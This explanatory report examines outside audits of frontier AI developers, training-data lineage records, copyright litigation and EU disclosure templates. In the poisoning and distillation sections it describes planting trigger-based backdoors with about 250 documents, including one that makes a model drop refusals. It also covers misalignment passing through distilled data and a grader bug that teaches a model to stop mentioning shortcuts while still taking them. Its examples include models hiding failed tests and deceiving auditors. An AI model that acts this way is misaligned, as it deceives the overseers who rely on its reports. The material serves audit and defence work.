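The rule has some merit, since employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and a company can later be held to a formal statement. But the rule will admit reassuring statements more easily than damaging ones. Apollo could correct for this by labelling every claim in its reports as independently verified, attested only, or refused.

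### The dismissals of October 2026

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three AI safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, while it was still negotiating with outside assessors. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals to their contact with outside safety organisations. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post at length. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to such organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he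 denies. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three dismissed researchers, in a joint letter to the company's safety committees, maintained that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI gives a different account in its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denies that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

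Both accounts may involve the same conversations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting that the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, though OpenAI said the misconduct went further. The company has not publicly said what the three researchers shared or did, so outsiders cannot tell whether it punished a leak or ordinary cooperation.

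The uncertainty harms the evaluators' work either way, because an employee who does not know what they may say will probably say less, including to an assessor on an approved project. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to embed auditors. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Its November terms partly settle the question for staff, since an employee on the approved list knows that the company has permitted the conversation. Employees who are not on the list, and who may know of a problem their managers do not, still have reason to stay silent.

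### Four levels of assurance

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* offer a scale for comparing the two programmes.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The peak of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all advanced AI |
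| AAL-2 | More about risks across the company, with greater access to non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions still | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

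Brundage and colleagues published the scale before either programme existed, so placing the programmes on it requires judgement. METR's work at Anthropic is closest to AAL-2. The team can check statements against internal systems and report on incidents and company practices as well as on models. The work falls well short of AAL-4 because six people who depend on the company for access could not rule out deliberate deception. The placement is also based on the programme's terms rather than its results. In late November, METR's list of publications included two reviews of chapters in Anthropic's August risk report, but no report labelled as the embedded team's work.

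Apollo's assessment falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Access to rewards and checkpoints lets Apollo test part of what OpenAI tells it, but the agreement limits it to four claims, specified models and periods, and approved employees. METR's work at OpenAI is in a similar position because it examines one training run in depth but not the rest of the company. METR's monitor assessment could broaden that scope. In an earlier three-week exercise, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system.

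Transluce's six-week pilot is closer to AAL-1, because it covers selected tests and its public results concern only released models. Goodfire's work doesn't fit on the scale, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's own researchers find and fix problems. That may well make the models safer, but it doesn't verify the company's claims for anyone else.

Together, the four assessments at OpenAI cover more than any one of them does, but they give a view of the whole company only if someone combines them. They will also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, and they recommend continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits. A team that stays inside the company is better placed to monitor continuously than one that leaves after six weeks.

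### How much access an audit needs

More access is not equally useful for every question. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied three resources: access to the audited model's internals (ℓ), the number of queries (*n*) and the size of the probe (*p*), which stands for computing power. For each combination they recorded the best score any of their probes achieved:

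*P*(ℓ, *n*, *p*)

Combinations with the same score lie on a "level curve". Suppose an auditor who sees only a model's answers needs 100 queries to reach a certain accuracy, while one who also sees the model's numerical confidence needs 25. These two combinations lie on the same curve, so a developer that refuses to reveal the confidence scores could offer 75 extra queries instead.

Goyal and colleagues ran the experiment on three audit tasks:

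- In the fairness audit, the probe estimated how far apart a model's average predictions were for two groups of people. It examined 1,650 small classifiers, and extra queries and computing power helped more than access.
- In the manipulation audit, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Here access to the model's hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and output, was decisive.
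- In the lie-detection audit, the probe judged whether replies from four open language models were lies. Access to the first hidden layer made a large difference and further layers added little. On kinds of lies that the probe had not seen in training, more access did not always help, but more computing power did.

The second result matters most when an auditor does not fully trust the company, because extra queries are a poor substitute for internal access if the answers may be false. The third result suggests that Apollo and Transluce, which both look for deception, could gain a good deal from limited access to model internals. Of the four assessments at OpenAI, only Goodfire's is built around internals, and its main audience is OpenAI.

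The experiments differ greatly from a real audit. The fairness and manipulation tests used small classifiers built for the purpose, and better audit methods might do more with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues also measured only access to the model itself. They suggest that others could extend the method to documents and logs, but they did not test the value of either, or of interviews with staff. Their results therefore don't show whether OpenAI's assessors need access to Slack.

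### Training data without its lineage

Goyal and colleagues also describe an earlier auditing game in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. This result supports giving evaluators both the weights and the data, though it doesn't show how much each helped.

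According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's announcement lists training data among the resources that assessors may receive, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo's terms are the clearest, because they include access to relevant datasets. METR can sample the model's attempts from the selected RL run, which are themselves training data. Transluce will read transcripts from earlier training runs, but its terms do not mention a pretraining corpus. At Anthropic, the reported exclusions do not cover training data in general, so METR may be able to see much of it.

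None of the announced terms requires the data's full lineage, which leaves a gap even in Apollo's assessment of whether training rewarded subversion. Suppose an earlier model hid its mistakes, and OpenAI used that model's answers as examples for a new one. The new model could learn the habit by imitation before RL began. Its reward records might then show no reward for hiding mistakes, and Apollo would find the cause only if the "relevant" datasets included those examples and a record of which model wrote them.

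## Fully recorded training data and the faults it can reveal

Training can introduce faults that tests of the finished model can miss. The model may have copied a bad habit from an older model's answers. An attacker may have slipped documents into the data. A model that wrote some of the examples may have passed on a trait that appears nowhere in the text. A scoring program may have read data it should not have had access to. With a full record of the training, an investigator can often find the cause, or at least narrow the search.

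### Poisoned documents

Data poisoning means adding material to a model's training data to change how the model behaves. An attacker can use it to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. An evaluator who does not know the trigger is unlikely to type it, so standard safety tests can miss the backdoor.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contains a trigger. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each model's training data. Each document contained up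 to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. For the smallest, trained on a standard 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%. If an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, as earlier researchers had assumed, an attack that took 250 documents on the smallest models would have taken about 5,400 on the largest.

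The team also tested a more worrying backdoor in fine-tuning. It trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These results do not establish that 250 documents could compromise a commercial model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later safety training. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean data. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might need more examples.

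Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have the advantage of moving second. The developer can inspect both the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the documents. If someone reports a suspicious phrase, the developer can search for it, trace the documents to their source and work out which checkpoints were trained on them. It can do none of this unless it kept the data and a record of when the model was trained on it.

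### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Developers often use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait from text with no apparent connection to that trait, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a student on the rest. The student may then choose the cat far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

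*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) warns that misalignment can spread through training data in the same way as a harmless fondness for cats. A politically biased model that writes code or mathematics for a training set could pass on its bias, even though a filter for political content would find nothing to remove.

The proposed explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. Let *δ* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* describe how the outputs on the training examples respond to small changes in weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jδ*. If training reduces the squared difference, its first step, of size *η*, changes the student's weights by

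Δ = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jδ*, so that *δ* · Δ = *η*‖*Jδ*‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the examples are about. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the original theory covers only a single training step from a shared starting point. Real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, so the theory makes the effect plausible but does not predict its strength.

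The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the instructions the student saw. In one experiment, students trained and tested under the same standard instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of replies, against 8.9% before training. When the researchers left out the instruction at testing, the figure fell to 12.9%. The full fine-tuning result is somewhat reassuring for developers that train all their models' weights. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

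*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) finds that hidden traits pass much more weakly between different models than between copies of the same one. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that a trait that looks faint or ambiguous in a small dataset can become more distinct as the dataset grows, so a small trial may be falsely reassuring. An auditor should therefore ask which model wrote the data, whether it shares a base model with the student, and how much data it wrote.

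Subliminal learning could also distort the test scores discussed earlier. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that behaviour associated with a benchmark passed from teacher to student even through lists of numbers. If the teacher had memorised a test, the student's score might be inflated even though a search of the student's data would not find the test questions.

### When a scoring program reads the reasoning

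OpenAI recommends hiding a model's chain of thought from automated graders, but a simple programming error can expose it. Suppose an engineer changes the format of the logs, and the scoring program for some coding tasks starts receiving the whole transcript instead of just the final answer. The program gives lower scores to attempts that mention taking a shortcut. By the end of training, the model's reasoning no longer mentions shortcuts, though the model may still take them.

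Tests of the finished model cannot easily distinguish a model that stopped taking shortcuts from one that stopped mentioning them. A list of training documents would not help, since the tasks were sound. The developer needs a record of each version of the scoring program and the input it received. If the record shows that the error affected three of 60 groups of tasks, and only between two checkpoints, the developer can compare the model's reasoning before and after, or restart training from the earlier checkpoint.

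### OLMo 3 as an open record

OLMo 3 is a family of language models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that includes the data and checkpoints from every stage of training, whereas many developers release only a model's final weights and call it open.

| Stage | Data used | Pool it came from |
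|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens: web pages (76%), scientific PDFs (14%), code (7%), mathematical and reference text | 9.31 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining, a shorter stage on selected data | 100 billion tokens: the best web pages and PDFs, code, and synthetic mathematics, questions and reasoning | 2.19 trillion tokens |
| Long-document training | 50 billion tokens for the smaller model, 100 billion for the larger | 640 billion tokens |
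| Fine-tuning and RL | Example answers, preference pairs and RL tasks for the different versions of the model | – |

The institute also publishes its training logs and the programs it used to filter data, train the models and test them, so outsiders can examine its mistakes. Before midtraining, the team searched the data for questions from its own benchmarks, so that the model could not memorise the answers. The first version of the search program failed on two reading tests, SQuAD and DROP, because of how it processed them. The team corrected the program and published the settings for both versions, so anyone can run both and see what the first missed. The team concentrated this search on the later stages because there is evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Outsiders who doubt that evidence can search the pretraining data too.

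Open data also help researchers interpret experiments on RL. In some studies, rewarding a model for the wrong things improved its test scores as much as rewarding correct answers. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that this can happen when the test was already in the model's training data. Researchers cannot check this if the model's data are secret. For OLMo 3, the team removed RL tasks that overlapped with earlier data and released the resulting dataset.

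Rebuilding the model is much harder than inspecting it. Training the first 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost roughly $2.75 million to rent. The pools contain only material that survived cleaning, so checking what the filters removed requires going back to the original web crawl. The institute gathered the scientific PDFs with its own crawler, and an outsider would have to collect them again.

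The published pretraining data are also a reconstruction. Ettinger and colleagues say the reconstruction includes all the tokens the model trained on and every document that contributed at least one. That is enough to search for a suspicious phrase, but it is weaker evidence than a manifest written during the run, because an outsider has to trust that the team reconstructed the data correctly.

The largest gap is in the synthetic data. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to write some of the reasoning examples, and GPT-4o-mini to turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. Outsiders can read those examples, but OpenAI has not released the training data for the models that wrote them. The risk of subliminal learning is probably lower here than between related models, because the institute trained OLMo 3 from scratch and did not start from a base model shared with OpenAI's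 models.

Other groups have released similar records. K2-V2, from the LLM360 project, is a fully open model with 70 billion weights. Its newer checkpoint, from January 2026, scores 72.9 on a set of mathematics tests, against 61.9 for the larger of the OLMo 3 base models, and 38.4 on code, against 39.7. Full disclosure is therefore compatible with useful models, but the release of OLMo 3 does not show that a company competing at the frontier could disclose as much and stay competitive.

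### Linking an answer to the training text

The Allen Institute also built OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, introduced it for datasets of trillions of tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The program divides the model's answer into tokens.
2. Starting from each new word, it looks for the longest run of tokens that also appears in the training data.
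3. It adjusts the ends of each match so that it does not cut words in half.
4. It discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

For example, in an answer about the singer Celine Dion, the tool matches the phrase that contains her date of birth. The search is fast because the tool uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the data sorted by the text that follows it. Each comparison halves the range left to search, so finding a phrase among 5.93 trillion positions takes only about 43 comparisons.

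A match shows that the text was in the training data, but the model might have given the same answer without that document. Small changes in wording also break the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, but beyond 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method.

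*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on the moral judgements of an earlier model, OLMo 2. Little of the output matched the training data. Of the matching words, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. A decision may be only a word or two long, which may partly explain its small share. An investigator would have learned little from the matches about why the model judged as it did. If a model had learned a trait from lists of numbers, the training data would contain no phrase about the trait to search for.

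### What an auditor needs on record

Commercial developers are unlikely to publish as much as the Allen Institute does, but they could keep a comparable record for an auditor. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single log of technical events and human decisions, from data collection to the use of the finished model. The proposal covers most of what a lineage audit requires. OLMo 3 and the experiments on poisoning and distillation show why each part matters.

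The record begins with where each part of the data came from, how the developer collected it and what its licence allows. The OLMo 3 team wanted to use SwallowMath, a set of rewritten mathematics pages, but it carried extra restrictions because its makers had used Meta's Llama models. The team instead had a different model, Qwen3, rewrite the same kind of pages. Without a record of this change, an auditor might confuse the two datasets and trace the rewritten text to the wrong model.

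Next comes the manifest, which the developer should write as the training program reads the files, so that nobody has to reconstruct it later.

The record needs to include the version of each filtering and deduplication program and the number of documents before and after it ran. OLMo 3's web data started as 252.6 billion documents. Basic filters cut them to 38.8 billion, removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The team divided the data into 32 parts to look for near-copies, which made up 23% of the documents overall. If one part had shown none, an auditor could suspect that the program had skipped it.

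An auditor who reads only the training examples that survived filtering could approve every one and miss a warning in the rejection rate. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes how unsafe behaviour passed from teacher to student models through filtered task records. In three cases, the filter rejected between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's output, but almost none of the output of ordinary teachers. The pattern of which examples survived might have carried the behaviour, although larger models passed it on even when the filter kept most of the data.

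A record of mixture weights shows how often the model saw each source. The pool for OLMo 3 held 137 billion tokens of code, but the model trained on 409 billion, so it saw each token about three times on average. The team also repeated the highest-rated web pages up to seven times. If 36 poisoned pages were each repeated seven times, the model would see a poisoned page more than 250 times in total, though repeated copies may be less effective for an attacker than different documents.

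The order of training data matters because later data can weaken or strengthen a fault. Souly and colleagues found that clean training after the last poisoned document can weaken a backdoor. An auditor therefore needs to know which data came before each checkpoint and how much came after.

For reinforcement learning, the developer should keep the tasks, the model's attempts and rewards, and every version of the scoring program with a description of its inputs. Ojewale and colleagues call for records of human feedback, the reward models trained on it and the runs that used those models. Finding a fault in the scoring code requires the more detailed records listed first.

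The entry for a teacher model should name its exact checkpoint and base model and describe how the student learned from it. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* found that a backdoor transferred weakly or not at all when the student was trained only on the teacher's text, but much more strongly when it was also trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible token. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment transferred even when the teacher only scored text that the student had written. A manifest of written examples would omit that teacher.

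Finally, the log should include approvals and waivers, with the name of the person responsible, the reason and the limits. Suppose a manager lets one experiment use a web source before it has been filtered for poisoned data. If nobody records that the waiver covered only that experiment, the unfiltered source may end up in the next model.

To make tampering visible, Ojewale and colleagues link the entries in a hash chain. The hash *hᵢ* of each entry *eᵢ* also depends on the hash before it:

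*hᵢ* = H(*eᵢ*, *hᵢ*₋₁)

If someone later alters entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. But anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite entry 40 and recompute every hash after it, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. An outside party that regularly stores a copy of the latest hash can detect both kinds of tampering, but not an event that nobody logged.

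The authors also wrote a small working version that adds the log to common fine-tuning tools with a few lines of code, which shows that the basic mechanism is easy to install. They did not test it on a large pretraining run, and they expect that heavily used systems could produce millions of entries, which auditors would need software to search.

### Following a fault through the lineage graph

These entries form a lineage graph, in which an arrow runs from each dataset or model to whatever the developer made from it. If a company discovers that an old model, A, hides failed software tests, it can find which of its other models might have inherited this behaviour by starting at A and following every arrow forwards.

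| Step | What the search finds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Coding answers that A wrote; preference judgements that A made |
| 2 | Checkpoint B, fine-tuned on the answers; a reward model trained on the judgements |
| 3 | Mathematics solutions that B wrote; checkpoint C, which the reward model scored during RL |
| 4 | Checkpoint D, trained on the mathematics solutions |
| 5 | Checkpoint E, fine-tuned from D and now on sale |

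The search finds eight descendants of A, including a product that was not trained on any text generated by A. Descent is only a reason to suspect a checkpoint, so the company still has to test each one. It should start with those that share a base model with their teacher.

Now suppose that the manifest lists the dataset of mathematics solutions with the correct hash, but the field for the model that wrote them is blank. The search finds five descendants but misses the solutions and checkpoints D and E. The company therefore tests three internal models but not the one its customers use.

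A more cautious search would treat every dataset of unknown authorship that is newer than A as a possible descendant of A. This would catch the mathematics solutions. But if the company has 40 such datasets, it must investigate all of them and every model trained on them. Filling in the field when someone creates the data takes almost no work by comparison.

The same search works on OLMo 3. If OpenAI announced a fault in o4-mini, outsiders could use the published record to find at least three groups of midtraining data in which GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote the reasoning. These cover mathematical reasoning, reasoning about code, and problems that a program can check. Together they contain about 999 million tokens, or 1% of the midtraining mix, and every later OLMo 3 model descends from that stage. Outsiders cannot search backwards from o4-mini, because the public record goes no further than its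 name. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies could bridge such gaps with signed references, which identify an entry in a private log and confirm a few facts about it without revealing the rest. An auditor with access to both logs could then follow the link.

### What outsiders found in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, a very large open collection of training images, shows both the benefit of open data and the harm of missing links in data lineage. *AI Data Transparency* (Worth, Snaith and colleagues, 2024) reports that it became public in December 2023 that the collection contained more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material. The paper says that Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, could produce such material because it was trained on this collection.

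Outsiders could examine the collection because it was open. Stanford researchers who investigated the case reported that poor documentation made it difficult to find out which other models had used it, and how. In the lineage graph, most of the arrows leading from the faulty dataset were missing. Those arrows mattered as much as the discovery of the fault, because correcting a dataset does not change models that have already learned from it.

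Worth and colleagues then examined how common the problem was among 54 AI systems that had featured in incidents reported between January 2022 and March 2024. They could identify the underlying model for only 25. They checked those 25 for ten kinds of public information about training data, such as its sources, size and licences. The average model had two, and nine had none. Only six had significant information about data sources, and none had any about licences. The public could not have traced a bad dataset through most of these systems. The survey is more than two years old, and it used only public documents, so the companies may have kept better records privately.

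### Private data, dangerous data and sheer volume

LAION-5B also supports the main objection to open data, that publishing a dataset distributes whatever is wrong with it. Anyone could download the collection, including people who wanted the illegal images. Personal information raises a similar problem on a larger scale.

Filtering before publication reduces these harms but will not remove them. The OLMo 3 team used a language model to look for personal information on the first page of each scientific PDF, and a smaller one to judge from the opening text what sort of document it was. The filter removed documents that contained personal information and were not meant for the public, so a conference paper could keep its authors' names and employers, but a bank statement with the same details had to go. This removed 4.9% of the remaining PDFs. Because the models read only the beginning of each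 document, they could have missed private details deep inside a long report.

For dangerous material, publishing a record of what the filters removed may be riskier than publishing the training data. If a developer removes pages about making pathogens and then releases a list of them, anyone who wants to make a pathogen can use the list to find those pages. But auditors need to see the rejected pages to check that the filter worked. The sensible solution is to publish only the number of pages removed and let auditors inspect the pages under supervision. A developer could also publish hashes instead of the data.

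As with other confidential records, these are reasons against publication, not against an audit. A private collection can contain the same illegal or personal material as an open one, and nobody outside the developer will discover it without an audit.

The other common objection is that nobody can read trillions of words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 34,000 years without a break to read OLMo 3's pretraining data. Auditors can read a random sample, but this reliably finds only common faults. If 1% of documents have a fault, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 250 of OLMo 3's 3.87 billion documents are poisoned, a sample of 100,000 has less than a 1% chance of including any.

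Computers can search the entire training record, provided the auditor knows what to look for. A complete record is therefore most valuable once there is a lead, such as a suspicious phrase, a faulty teacher model or a filter with an odd rejection rate. The auditor can then find every affected file and checkpoint without reading the rest. To find faults that nobody suspects, the developer still depends on tests of the model's behaviour and on auditors who notice inconsistent counts.

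## Training data shown under court order and under disclosure laws

In US copyright suits, judges have let the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts search AI developers' training data under confidentiality orders. Everyone else has to rely on the summaries that the European Union and California now require developers to publish.

### The inspections in New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. To prove this, the newspaper's experts needed to search the training data. The *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, sets the terms for inspecting Microsoft's data. Microsoft provides the data in a secure room, on a laptop that is cut off from unauthorised computers and has tools for viewing and searching. A separate *Stipulation and Order Regarding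 Protective Order* (2025) governs confidentiality in this case and in related suits by other news organisations.

Microsoft has to provide the data as it keeps them in the ordinary course of business, so it cannot prepare a tidier version for the inspection. But the experts then depend on how well Microsoft kept its records. If nobody recorded which files went into which model, an expert could find a Times article on the laptop without being able to tell which models were trained on it.

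The experts searched OpenAI's data on virtual machines the company had set up. In November 2024, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results on one of these machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the lawyers could not use it to show where the articles had appeared. The lawyers had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the plaintiffs had requested. An auditor could guard against such a loss by keeping a separate log of every search, with hashes of the results. The log would also let a second auditor repeat the work.

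A court can demand more evidence from a developer than an embedded evaluator can. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million records of its models' output. The records date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop its models from repeating copyrighted books and articles. Later records would be weaker evidence, because the filter could hide what a model had memorised.

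Courts can also punish a company that destroys evidence. In The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI*, filed in July 2026, the news plaintiffs asked the judge to instruct the jury that OpenAI had deleted billions of output logs. They also asked that OpenAI pay for the time their lawyers and experts had spent searching its data. These are the plaintiffs' allegations, and the case was still awaiting trial when they filed the motion.

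The plaintiffs pay the experts who have this deep access, so the experts are not independent. They have good reason to look hard for copied articles but little reason to look for evidence that helps OpenAI. They also would not search for poisoned documents or ask which older models wrote the training examples, because neither matters to a copyright claim. The confidentiality order also limits how much the public can learn from their findings.

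### The book files in Bartz v. Anthropic

In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors accused the company of training Claude on pirated books. The source of the files decided much of the case. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge William Alsup accepted training on legally purchased books but not on pirated ones. A pirated novel can contain the same words as a purchased one, so showing which Anthropic had used required a record of where each file came from. Neither examining the finished model nor searching its training text could have shown this.

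According to AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* (2026), the files came from LibGen and PiLiMi, two collections of pirated books. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, and more if the list grew. The number of works mattered because US law allows a court to award $750 to $150,000 per infringed work, with the highest sums reserved for wilful infringement. For 500,000 works, that is $375 million to $75 billion.

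After a hearing in May, the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The judge approved the settlement on 20 July and overruled all 53 objections, according to Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (2026). Rightsholders had made claims for 91.3% of the works, and those who opted out held rights in 1,802 works, or about 0.4%. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several objectors have since appealed. Because the parties settled, no appeal court reviewed Alsup's distinction between purchased and pirated books in this case.

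### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which covers every stage of training and applies to open models as well as commercial ones.

| Part of the template | What developers must disclose | What they can leave out |
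|---|---|---|
| General information | Model name, types of data, size in three broad bands, latest collection date | Exact size and mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Names of those that exceed 3% of all the public data of one type | Names of smaller ones |
| Private datasets | Whether they used any; names of unlicensed ones that are already publicly known | Licensors and other names |
| Scraped websites | Crawlers, dates, kinds of content and the top 10% of domains by amount scraped | Other domains and individual pages |
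| User data | Which products it came from | Amounts |
| Synthetic data | Names of generating models on the market and a description of others | Amounts, prompts and exact checkpoints |
| Other sources | A description, for example of human feedback used in RL | RL tasks and scoring programs |
| Processing | How they respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Filters that improve the model's abilities |

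A developer that scraped five million domains would have to list 500,000 of them, but a small blog that was scraped might still not be among them. Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain, but this is voluntary.

These thresholds suit copyright owners better than safety auditors. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor, far too few to bring a dataset near the 3% threshold. The size bands are even less informative, because the middle band for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000, and the top band has no upper limit. Maynard, a blogger who compares the summaries, found that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and a small open model with three billion weights were all in the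 top band.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to check whether developers have filled in the template correctly, request corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

The AI Office can easily spot a missing domain list but will have more trouble detecting a false one, because it does not plan to check whether a developer used particular content. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that rightsholders still have to prove in national courts that a developer used their work. Officials may learn more from the technical documentation that the Act also requires. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)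 advises developers to keep this documentation consistent with the public summary.

### Two summaries line by line

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, follow the same template. The table's last column gives a question an auditor might ask and how far the two companies' answers would help with it.

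| Line | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Audit question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model it modifies | None | "Not applicable" | Did it inherit faults from an older model's weights? Apparently not |
| Text used | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | How often did it see each source? No answer |
| Latest data | 6 August 2026 | July 2026 | Could it have memorised a test published in October? Probably not |
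| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face | Was a known bad page in the data? No answer without the version of the crawl |
| Licensed data | Chose "Other" and described broad partnerships | Yes, text and images | Who supplied it? No answer |
| Crawler | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026 | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 | Which crawler should a site owner have blocked? Answered |
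| Main domains | Categories, such as patent and government sites | Categories, and endings such as .com and .org | Did it scrape a particular site? No answer |
| User data | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings | Chats and coding sessions that users allow; employees' use of internal models | Could internal use have fed back into training? Yes for Anthropic; unclear for OpenAI |
| Models that wrote synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4; unnamed internal and outside models | Types of model only; some were unreleased Anthropic models | Did a faulty model write examples? A lead for OpenAI, none for Anthropic |
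| Data for RL | Not separately described | Prompts and preference data | Did the scoring program reward cheating? No answer |
| Other sources | Examples of professional work, written by people | Physical texts | Which people or books? No answer |
| Removal of illegal content | Filters, which "may include" keywords, hashes and classifiers | Filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking | Did the filters run on every file? No answer |

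Neither company lists its main domains, although the template asks for them. Both name Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, but not the version. Common Crawl issues new versions regularly, so naming the version would take little effort and let outsiders search the same pages.

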